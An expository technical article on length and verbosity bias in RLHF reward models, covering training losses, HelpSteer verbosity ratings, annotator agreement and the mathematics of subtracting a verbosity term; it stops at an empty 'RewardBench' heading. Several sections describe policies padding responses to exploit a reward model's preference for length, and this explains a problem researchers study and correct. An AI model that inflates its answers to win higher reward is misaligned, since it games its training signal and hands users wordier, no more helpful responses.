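# Reward models that separate verbosity from helpfulness: attribute conditioning, multi-objective heads and decorrelation

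## How reward models learn to prefer long responses

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response to it, and outputs a score. The score stands in for human judgment during training, when the language model generates far more responses than people could read. By 2023 researchers had shown that these scores tend to rise with the length of the response, even when the extra text adds nothing, and that language models trained on them become long-winded. In one family of remedies, researchers ask human raters to score separately how helpful and how verbose a response is, then use the second rating to correct the first. Whether that can work depends a good deal on how length comes to affect the score.

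### From judgments to a trained policy

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses. They then collect judgments of responses and train a reward model on them, usually starting from a copy of the fine-tuned model. Last, they train the fine-tuned model, now called the *policy*, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback need not be human. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between two answers to a question, and Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful.

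A reward model is a language model with a different last layer, a linear layer called a *head*. The model processes the prompt and response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). At the last token, the layer before the head outputs a vector of numbers called the hidden state. The head multiplies each entry of this vector by a weight and adds up the results to get the score.

Developers can use the judgments in several ways. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-n selection samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the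 policy.

### Two losses, and what each throws away

Most reward models learn from pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The underlying assumption is that $\sigma$ of the difference in scores equals the probability that a rater picks $y_w$. Training lowers the loss by pushing the two scores apart in the right direction.

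The label on each pair carries one bit, which records the preferred response. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, object to using only this bit when the raters supplied much more information. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains ratings from 1 to 5 on several properties of each response, but people who train Bradley-Terry reward models on it first convert the ratings to pairs. A pair rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

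The loss also does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Any quantity $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores and will cancel in the subtraction, so the data cannot determine $b(x)$. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons many different reward functions explain the same preference data equally well. Because this offset can vary by prompt, scores for responses to two different prompts are hard to compare.

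A regression reward model learns from ratings of single responses instead. If $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state, $W$ the weights of $k$ heads and $s$ the vector of $k$ ratings that a response received, the loss is the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big\lVert W^{\top} h(x,y) - s \big\rVert^2$$

Each of the $k$ ratings is for one *attribute*, a property such as correctness or verbosity, and each attribute has its own head. The ratings preserve the distance between a 1 and a 5 but lose any difference smaller than one step of the scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) could measure this loss because their annotators rated two responses separately and then had to choose one, with no ties allowed. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still agreed on a winner 45.5% of the time.

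The same team trained both kinds of model on the same prompts and responses, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0%, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5%. Weighting each pair by how strongly the annotators preferred the winner raised Bradley-Terry to 92.7%, which suggests that most of the gap arose because the plain loss ignores the strength of preferences. The best result, 93.7%, came from training with the regression loss first and then the weighted Bradley-Terry loss. As of late 2024, then, the two losses differed little in accuracy. Their important difference for the length problem is that a regression model can output several scores, while a Bradley-Terry model outputs only one.

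### How length gets into the score

Researchers usually report the link between reward and length as a correlation. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on their ranks, so it also reaches 1 when one quantity always rises with the other along a curve.

The training data slightly favor longer responses. Singhal and colleagues found that the preferred response was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack and 63.1% for RLCD. The reward models trained on these data favor length much more strongly. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the mean Pearson correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The WebGPT model picked the preferred response in 61.5% of pairs, about six percentage points better than a rule that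 always picks the longer one.

A tilt of 56 to 44 seems to turn into a correlation of 0.72 partly because length is one of the easiest things to read from a hidden state. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how well language models follow length instructions, predicts the length of a finished response from the hidden state at its last token. For Qwen2.5-7B, this works well from the second layer onward. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of hidden-state entries can also estimate the number of tokens still to come, with between 57% and 88% of the error of a statistical baseline on natural-language datasets.

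Both results concern models that generate text. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They averaged the final hidden states for concise correct answers to grade-school maths problems, did the same for padded versions, and subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction. Then they removed that direction from the hidden state of an older reward model built on DeBERTa, a comparatively small language model. On RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench with quite different prompts, the Spearman correlation between the model's rewards and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. At least in that model, a single direction accounted for nearly all of the correlation.

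A linear head picks up such a direction readily. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the head's weights $w$ shows that each pair changes them by an amount proportional to

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

If the head starts near zero, every pair has about the same influence, and the first updates move $w$ toward the average difference between preferred and rejected hidden states. If preferred responses are longer on average, that difference has a component along the length direction, and the head gives length a positive weight. Later updates could remove that weight, but only if the model learns other features of the responses that explain the preferences better.

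Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs over several epochs and found that, for most pairs, the reward model scored the two responses almost equally throughout. In most pairs with a large gap, the preferred response was longer. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually given the higher score to a longer, rejected response. The researchers also tried balancing the data by dropping pairs until the preferred response was equally likely to be longer or shorter at every size of length difference. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and score (it went to −0.13), but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing. On Stack, the correlation was −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. A reward model can evidently learn something other than length, but on WebGPT it learned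 little else, and on RLCD it kept using length.

### What the policy does with it

The policy meets the reward through an objective that also penalizes drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The policy that maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If the reward contains a small bonus of $c$ per token, and one of two equally good responses is 100 tokens longer, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer one by $\exp(100c/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, and a hypothetical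 bonus of 0.001 per token, the factor is about twelve. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a small length bonus can still move the policy a long way.

In the best-documented case, WebGPT, PPO raised the average response length from 100 tokens to 230 and the reward by 0.82. To see how much of the gain remained at equal length, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each bin. The average improvement, weighted by bin size, was 0.02, or about 2% of the total gain. That figure is shaky because few of the old and new responses overlapped in length. With a higher $\beta$, which held lengths closer together, the share of the gain that remained at equal length rose to 15%. Under standard PPO, this share was 27% for RLCD and 53% for Stack, the other two datasets.

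The longer responses may still have been better than the starting model's, since judges simulated with OpenAI models preferred them 58% of the time. But in the same experiments, a variant that rescaled the rewards during training produced responses averaging 128 tokens, and these won 49% of comparisons against the 230-token ones, which is not statistically different from 50%. The extra hundred or so tokens therefore brought no improvement that the judges could detect. These judges may also favor long responses, which would have helped the 230-token policy.

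In the same paper, the researchers replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close a response came to a target length. The resulting policy's responses averaged 118 tokens and beat the starting model's 56% of the time. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced a higher average length, 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time, so the judges were apparently not rewarding length alone. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the policy from padding with repetition, so the easiest way to write longer responses was to be more descriptive. If so, length and quality can increase together even under a reward based only on length, which makes it hard to tell which part of a length increase is bias.

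### The bias in newer models

Developers have known about length bias for years, but newer reward models still show it in a different form. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in how padded they were. The models they tested favored the padded version 60.1% of the time. They tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Of the five kinds of superficial feature studied, the judges disagreed most with the human majority on length and vagueness.

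Fein and colleagues found a significant effect of length in all five reward models they examined, four of which were at or near the top of the field. They had each model choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to a maths problem, then replaced the correct answer, about 171 words on average, with a padded version of about 477. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded. The DeBERTa model chose it more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often, so they could prefer a short incorrect answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data against verbosity and seem to have overcorrected.

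One of these overcorrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still shows a Spearman correlation of 0.267 between reward and length on RewardBench 2. This can be consistent with overcorrection, because the longer responses in a mixed collection may be better, or may belong to prompts that receive high scores for other reasons. The second effect can be considerable. On AlpacaEval, a set of general chat prompts, Lamparth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.316 (the mean absolute value over five reward models) when they pooled all prompts, whereas Fein's team found 0.10 when they computed it within each prompt's responses. Training and best-of-n selection compare responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figure is probably more relevant.

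Chat models still write more than people ask for. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a few words or a single line of code, such as a question about the capital of Australia. The median number of excess characters differed about tenfold between models. The benchmark does not trace the excess to reward models, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

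Curating data and balancing pairs both work on a single score that already mixes length and quality. Methods that use attribute ratings try to separate the two from the start. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on ArmoRM, a reward model with many heads, imagine a score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. If the model output the two parts separately, a developer could see the problem and base the score on helpfulness alone. Verbosity ratings might make this split possible, because they give the model examples of long responses that raters found helpful and others that they found merely long. The ratings help only to the extent that raters can make the distinction themselves, and when a question calls for a detailed answer, the same detail makes a response both long and helpful.

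## What annotators rate when they rate verbosity

Researchers at NVIDIA collected verbosity ratings for two datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. While working with Open Assistant, a dataset in which volunteers rated responses for quality, creativity and humor, they kept finding responses that were wrong, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, therefore asked annotators to score each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including verbosity.

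### The five scales

Helpfulness is the overall judgment of how well the response gives the user what they wanted. Correctness covers truth and completeness, so a response loses points for leaving out something the prompt required. Coherence covers clarity and consistency, and repetition counts against it. Complexity runs from words and sentences that a child can follow to the professional language of a lawyer or scientist. Verbosity runs from the shortest possible response to a lengthy, wordy or very detailed one, relative to what the user would expect from the prompt.

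A 4 is the best score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but verbosity and complexity ratings only describe the response. A 0 for verbosity means the response contains nothing beyond what the prompt asked for, and a 2 means its length is adequate, neither wordy nor especially concise. A 4 means the response is very long for the prompt, and whether that is good or bad depends on the other ratings.

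Verbosity depends on the prompt, while length is only a count of tokens or characters. NVIDIA illustrated this to annotators with a yes-or-no question. The bare response "yes" is succinct, while a response that also restates the question and explains the reasoning is verbose. Two responses of the same length can therefore get different ratings. In the guidelines' sample ratings, one response was even rated more verbose than a longer response to a different prompt. The shorter one, an eight-word sentence, got a 2 because the prompt asked for a yes or no on whether a paragraph contained religious comments. The longer one got a 1 for fifteen words copied from the opening sentence of a text about blue light, where the prompt asked for a two-sentence summary.

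Complexity is easier to confuse with verbosity, because detailed responses often use technical words. The guidelines separate the two by defining complexity in terms of vocabulary and sentence structure. Two other summaries of the blue-light text both got a 2 for verbosity, but one got a 3 for complexity and the other a 2. The introduction to the HelpSteer paper instead describes complexity as intellectual depth, meaning whether a response takes expertise to write. Annotators worked from the guidelines, so the guidelines' definition is safer to assume when using the ratings.

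### Hard cases

If a user asks for a 1,000-word essay and gets one, the verbosity score should be about 2 by the wording of the scale, since the length is adequate for the request. If the user doesn't specify a length, the annotator has to guess what the user expected. The *HelpSteer2* guidelines (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) add that annotators should judge the response as a whole, so a very long list usually counts as verbose even if each item is brief. In their example, a user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema and gets about twenty short items, which score 4 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness.

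A short response can still be padded. In the question about religious comments, the one-word response "No" scored 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while the eight-word sentence was equally correct but scored 3 for helpfulness. A character count would barely separate the two and would put both far below almost any other response.

Annotators should give a long, wrong response a high verbosity rating and a low correctness rating. The 2024 guidelines make the independence of the two ratings explicit for short responses, by stating that a false answer can still be succinct.

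Annotators were told to give a verbosity rating of 4 whether the length came from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so the verbosity rating alone doesn't identify padding. Padded responses combine a high verbosity rating with a low rating for something else, such as coherence if the response repeats itself. A method that penalizes verbosity without using the other ratings will penalize useful detail along with padding.

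*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* describes a human study on HelpSteer2 data in which crowdworkers chose between responses, weighing helpfulness and verbosity equally.

The instructions in this 2025 paper defined verbosity as how appropriate the length and level of detail were, so a higher score meant a more appropriate length. The crowdworkers were therefore judging a different property from the one in the dataset, which uses NVIDIA's scale, where a higher score just means more text.

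### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

About half of HelpSteer's 10,459 prompts came from Scale AI, a data-annotation company, and the rest from templates. Many of the prompts contained a reference text to summarize, rewrite or extract information from. One 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt. About 200 annotators in the United States, who had passed a test on 35 sample responses, rated the responses, with only one annotator per response. After quality checks, the dataset had 37,120 rated responses.

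HelpSteer2 is smaller, but NVIDIA put much more work into each rating. Over 95% of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt has two responses from different sources, mostly several generations of NVIDIA models, with some from the open model Mixtral and 5.9% from human writers. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, drawn from a pool of about 1,000. NVIDIA kept the three annotations that agreed most, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and then dropped the roughly 10% of samples where helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. About half of all annotations went unused. The final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

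### How far annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one annotator gave a rating of $i$ and another gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two had rated independently. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the difference between ratings is squared, a 4-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a 1-point disagreement.

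| Stage | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.342 | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 |
| After clearer instructions and quality checks | 0.536 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| Final dataset | 0.548 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 |

The last filter was based only on helpfulness, which is probably why it raised agreement on helpfulness by 0.085 but on verbosity by only 0.012. Keeping only the annotations that agree also raises kappa automatically, so new annotators would probably have a lower kappa than the one in the bottom row.

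Much of the difference in agreement between helpfulness (0.791) and verbosity (0.548) comes from the narrower spread of the verbosity ratings, so it overstates how much harder verbosity is to judge. If two annotators use the scale in the same way, the average squared gap between their ratings is $2\sigma^2(1-\kappa)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With the published standard deviations (0.757 for verbosity and 1.270 for helpfulness), the typical gap is about 0.7 points for verbosity and 0.8 for helpfulness. Both figures are rough, since the standard deviations describe ratings already averaged over annotators. Annotators seem to have disagreed by similar amounts on the two attributes, but the same disagreement lowers $\kappa$ more for verbosity because most responses have similar verbosity ratings.

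For a model that has to predict the ratings, this noise sets a ceiling. If annotators' errors are independent and kappa approximates the correlation between two annotators, the average of three ratings has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{3\kappa}{1+2\kappa}$$

which comes to 0.78 for verbosity and 0.92 for helpfulness. Even a model that knew the true value exactly would correlate with the averaged ratings at only $\sqrt{R}$, or 0.89 for verbosity and 0.96 for helpfulness. HelpSteer, with one annotator per response, was probably much noisier. If its annotators agreed only as well as those in HelpSteer2's initial collection, the ceiling for verbosity would be about 0.58.

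Random errors in the ratings don't bias a regression model, because squared-error training teaches it the average rating for similar responses, though it needs more examples to learn that average. The errors do more harm when a developer uses the raw ratings to estimate how much helpfulness changes with verbosity. Errors in the verbosity ratings shrink the estimated slope to about $R$ times its true value, so a correction based on it would leave roughly a fifth of the effect in place.

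### What the correlations with helpfulness mean

Helpfulness was only weakly related to verbosity in the first dataset, and hardly at all in the second. The figures are Pearson correlations with the helpfulness rating:

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |
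| Length in characters | 0.1951 | 0.0845 |

In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues found that the other four attributes together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so verbosity can have almost no linear effect once correctness is known. This may be because correctness includes completeness. Longer responses leave out less, and annotators may have rewarded them for that rather than for their length.

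NVIDIA attributes the drop in correlation from 0.2555 to 0.0600 to verbosity having less influence on how annotators judged helpfulness in HelpSteer2. That may be true, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for the correlations to establish it.

Part of the fall in correlation comes from changes in the spread of the ratings. A correlation equals the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting helpfulness from verbosity, multiplied by the standard deviation of verbosity divided by that of helpfulness. Between the datasets, the standard deviation of verbosity fell from 0.929 to 0.757, while that of helpfulness rose from 0.979 to 1.270. In HelpSteer, each extra point of verbosity went with about 0.27 points of helpfulness. With the same slope, the correlation would still have dropped to about 0.16, and that accounts for half of the observed fall. The rest comes from the slope,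 which dropped to about 0.10.

The responses had changed too. Their average length tripled, from 497 to 1,493 characters, and their average verbosity rose from 1.53 to 2.00. Extra text is more likely to supply something missing when a response is short. The slopes for length fit this explanation, since an extra 1,000 characters was associated with about 0.45 more points of helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.10 in HelpSteer2.

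There may even be a best level of verbosity, with helpfulness falling off on both sides. Suppose that helpfulness $h$ peaks at a verbosity $v$ of 2, so that $h = a - b(v-2)^2$, and that verbosity ratings are spread symmetrically around their mean $\mu$. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(v,h) = 2b\,(2-\mu)\,\sigma^2$$

Suppose, for illustration, that helpfulness peaks at a verbosity of 2. The slope of helpfulness against verbosity is then positive at HelpSteer's mean verbosity of 1.53 and zero at HelpSteer2's mean of 2.00. Annotators could care about verbosity equally in both datasets and still produce a correlation near zero in HelpSteer2, so such a correlation doesn't prove that verbosity has no bearing on helpfulness.

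NVIDIA also generated some of the HelpSteer2 responses with a model trained to match requested attribute values, and picked those values at random. This would tend to weaken any correlation between verbosity and quality in the responses themselves.

The instructions are another possible cause. The verbosity scale barely changed between the datasets, but HelpSteer2's annotators rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, and then chose between them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that they had to penalize unnecessary verbosity when choosing, and to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Annotators used to these rules might also have given wordy responses lower helpfulness ratings. Verbosity would then still affect those ratings, but it would lower them instead of raising them. Having the 2024 annotators rate a sample of the 2023 responses would help separate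 these explanations.

### Where else the label exists, and what became of it

Few other datasets include verbosity ratings. Open Assistant has none, and HH-RLHF, a large set of human preference pairs from Anthropic, has no attribute ratings at all. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, but not verbosity. ArmoRM trains on UltraFeedback, so it needs another source for its verbosity ratings.

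NVIDIA did not collect attribute ratings for its next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40,476 comparisons, in which three to five annotators chose the better of two responses, said how much better it was, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. They give no reason for leaving out verbosity when they describe the collection. The closest thing to a reason is a result from the previous year in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where a regression model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% of the model trained on helpfulness alone. In that paper, Wang and colleagues added that a single score is simpler to use, because the attributes can't conflict and nobody has to choose weights for them.

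The 2025 guidelines build on the earlier rules for choosing between responses, so annotators were probably still expected to penalize verbosity, even though they no longer recorded it. Length still affected the resulting reward models. Wang and colleagues tested a model trained on the English-language comparisons with pairs of correct and incorrect responses. It scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was verbose. For a model trained on the comparisons in other languages, the same change lowered the figure from 84.7% to 78.3%. Neither model was trained on verbosity ratings, so the difference between them must have come from something else in the data, such as the prompts, the responses or the separate pools of annotators.

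## What subtracting length removes, and how to measure what remains

With a verbosity score in hand, the simplest correction is to subtract a multiple of it from the reward. If $r$ is the reward for a response and $v$ is its verbosity, the corrected reward is

$$r' = r - \lambda v$$

The developer picks a reference dataset and sets $\lambda$ so that $r'$ and $v$ have zero correlation there. The covariance of $r'$ with $v$ is $\operatorname{Cov}(r,v) - \lambda\operatorname{Var}(v)$, so the Pearson correlation is zero when

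$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,v)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)}$$

This is the slope of the best-fitting line for predicting reward from verbosity, and the same formula works for length. In ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues subtract verbosity from each of the other attributes in this way, but aim for a Spearman correlation of zero.

### What a perfect reward would lose

Imagine a reward that equals helpfulness $h$ exactly and has no length bias. If helpfulness correlates with verbosity at $\rho$ in the reference data, the subtraction still changes the reward. Both $\operatorname{Cov}(r',h)$ and $\operatorname{Var}(r')$ come to $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(h)$, so

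$$\operatorname{Corr}(r',h) = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and verbosity ratings have a correlation of 0.06, so the corrected reward would correlate with helpfulness at 0.998. That figure would be 0.967 for HelpSteer, where the ratings have a correlation of 0.2555, and 0.80 for a hypothetical correlation of 0.6. If helpfulness and verbosity follow a joint normal distribution, the more helpful response in a randomly drawn pair still gets the higher score with probability $1 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two ratings. This probability is 98%, 92% and 80% for the three cases.

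No other method of decorrelation can produce a score whose correlation with helpfulness exceeds $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, because a score uncorrelated with verbosity can only track the part of helpfulness that verbosity doesn't predict. The same limit applies to a model trained to have zero correlation with length, with $\rho$ as the correlation between helpfulness and length.

The HelpSteer limit of 0.967 may be too high, because errors in ratings pull correlations toward zero. If HelpSteer's annotators agreed only as well as those in HelpSteer2's first round, and made independent errors on the two attributes, the underlying correlation would be about 0.64 instead of 0.2555, and the limit would fall to 0.77. Independence is doubtful, since the same person gave both ratings, but the calculation shows how much the limit depends on the quality of the ratings.

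### When the reward also contains a length bonus

Now let the reward be $r = h + cv$, where $c$ is the size of the length bias, and scale $h$ and $v$ to have a standard deviation of 1. The slope of reward on verbosity is $\lambda = \rho + c$, which gives

$$r' = h + cv - (\rho + c)v = h - \rho v$$

Subtraction removes the bias completely, whatever its size, but it also removes the part of helpfulness that verbosity predicts. The result is the same as subtracting from a reward that had no bias. For a positive $\rho$ below about 0.71, subtraction improves the reward when $c$ exceeds $\rho/(1-2\rho^2)$. For a larger $\rho$, it makes the reward worse no matter how large the bias was.

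In the table, the bias is $c = 0.5$, meaning that one standard deviation of verbosity adds half as much reward as one standard deviation of helpfulness.

| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity | Reward's correlation with helpfulness before | After | Smallest bias for which subtraction helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| 0.2555 | 0.919 | 0.967 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.956 | 0.80 | 2.14 |

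Real rewards also contain errors unrelated to helpfulness or length, and these errors increase the relative loss. If they vary as much as helpfulness, subtracting length at $\rho = 0.6$ lowers an unbiased reward's correlation with helpfulness from 0.71 to 0.50.

A developer who looks only at rewards and verbosity can measure $\lambda$, the sum of $\rho$ and $c$, but not either term separately. A $\lambda$ of 0.6 could come from a reward with a large bias or one with no bias, and in the second case subtraction only does harm.

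### Length as a nuisance or as a means

The case for subtracting all of $\lambda v$ rests on four premises:

1. In the reference data, the reward rises with verbosity.
2. Adding useless text to a response would raise its reward too.
3. In the reference data, the more verbose responses are no more helpful on average.
4. The link between reward and verbosity is a straight line, with the same slope for every prompt and for the responses the policy will write later.

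A correlation shows only that reward rises with verbosity. To test whether useless text raises the reward, researchers have to add it to responses and compare the scores, as Fein and colleagues did with maths answers. Whether verbose responses are more helpful depends on what the extra text contains, and researchers have made different assumptions about this.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, treat length as an undesirable mediator. They assume that the choice of language model affects a judge's verdict directly, through response quality, and indirectly, through response length. They want to remove the indirect effect, which makes sense if no part of it is worth keeping. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) instead splits a response's appeal into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency,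 and information mass, the amount of information it contains. In its controlled experiments, length affected the judges' verdicts through information mass. If so, part of the preference for long responses is a preference for content, although a response can contain more information than the user wanted.

Length can be a nuisance, as in the question about the capital of Australia from the benchmark by Borisov and colleagues. Suppose one response is "Canberra", and another adds a greeting, some history and an offer of further help. Careful judges rate both 4 for helpfulness, and rate them 0 and 3 for verbosity. The reward model was trained on judgments from raters who overvalued length, so it adds 0.3 per point of verbosity and scores the responses 4.0 and 4.9. Subtraction with $\lambda = 0.3$ correctly brings both scores to 4.0.

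A response sometimes also needs to be longer to be complete. Suppose someone asks how to jump-start a car. One response says only to connect the two batteries and start the engine (helpfulness 2, verbosity 1). Another gives the order in which to attach the clamps and says where the last one should go (helpfulness 4, verbosity 3). An unbiased reward scores them 2 and 4. If each extra point of verbosity goes with one point of helpfulness in the reference data, $\lambda$ is 1 and subtraction gives both responses a score of 1, erasing a real difference in helpfulness. The slopes measured in the HelpSteer datasets are smaller, so the 2-point gap would shrink only to 1.46 at HelpSteer's slope of 0.27 and to 1.80 at HelpSteer2's 0.10.

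Separate helpfulness ratings partly solve this problem. The developer can fit the reward to helpfulness and verbosity together, estimate how much it rises with verbosity among equally helpful responses, and subtract only that amount. In the car example, the estimate would be zero and the scores wouldn't change. But errors in the helpfulness ratings would make some real quality look like length bias. And if annotators gave long responses too much credit for helpfulness, the estimate would miss that part of the bias. The second problem seems likely in practice. According to Dubois and colleagues, the developers of AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat models, originally did not control for length because people showed similar biases in the data the developers examined.

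### Why zero correlation can hide a preference for length

Developers usually compute the correlation over a pooled dataset that contains many prompts. The covariance in such a dataset has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,v) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r,v \mid x)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[v \mid x]\big)$$

The first term is the average covariance among responses to the same prompt. The second reflects whether prompts that tend to get verbose responses also tend to get high rewards. The two terms can cancel, as in this example with length in place of verbosity:

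| Prompt | Length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3.0 |
| A | 200 | 4.0 |
| B | 300 | 2.5 |
| B | 400 | 3.5 |

Over the four responses, the correlation between reward and length is zero. Yet for each prompt the longer response scores one point higher, and this is the comparison that matters in training. Conversely, if a reward doesn't depend on length within each prompt but is higher for prompts that need long responses, $\lambda$ is positive, and subtracting $\lambda v$ makes the model favor short responses when it didn't before.

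The problem is worse for a Bradley-Terry model, because its training data do not determine the offset $b(x)$ for each prompt. Two such models could rank every pair of responses to the same prompt identically but have different values of $\lambda$ when a developer pools the prompts, so their rankings might differ after subtraction. Computing $\lambda$ from each response's deviation from its prompt's average avoids this, because the offsets cancel. The gap on AlpacaEval between the pooled correlation from Lamparth's team and the within-prompt correlation from Fein's team suggests that the choice matters in practice.

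Even when the within-prompt correlation between reward and length averages zero, the reward model may prefer long responses to some prompts and short responses to others. Users may want this, since a factual question and an essay request call for different lengths. It may also be a bias that changes direction between topics, and the average correlation doesn't distinguish the two.

A $\lambda$ fitted to one set of responses can also fail on another. Suppose the length bonus is $0.1v^2$ and verbosity $v$ in the reference data is spread symmetrically around 1.5. The fitted slope is then 0.3. If training moves the policy's responses to a verbosity of around 3, the bonus there rises by about 0.6 per point, so the correction removes only half of the bias. If the bonus flattened out instead, the same correction would penalize long responses too much. *ODIN* raises the same difficulty for a length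 penalty during reinforcement learning, where the covariance between reward and length can keep changing as the policy's responses change. The paper therefore treats the penalty's coefficient as a setting to tune.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

Zero correlation with length guarantees little, so researchers also test how well a corrected reward model ranks responses. The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

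The weakness of accuracy as a measure is that length bias can raise it. In the test set for *ODIN*, always picking the longer response would be right for 66% of pairs. On such data, removing a model's length bias can lower its accuracy even if the model judges content no worse than before.

Splitting accuracy by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter shows how much a reward model relies on length. Suppose the preferred response is longer in two thirds of a test's pairs. One model is right in 90% of those pairs and 40% of the rest, while another is right in 75% and 70%. Both have an overall accuracy of 73.3%, but the first relies far more on length. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the first would score 65% and the second 72.5%.

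An unbiased model need not have equal accuracy on the two groups, though. Pairs in which people preferred the shorter response may be harder, for example because the longer one contains a subtle error. If the raters overvalued length, some labels are also wrong, and a model that ignores length will seem to make mistakes on those pairs. The split is more useful for comparing two models on the same data than for measuring bias in absolute terms.

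### RewardBench and its successor

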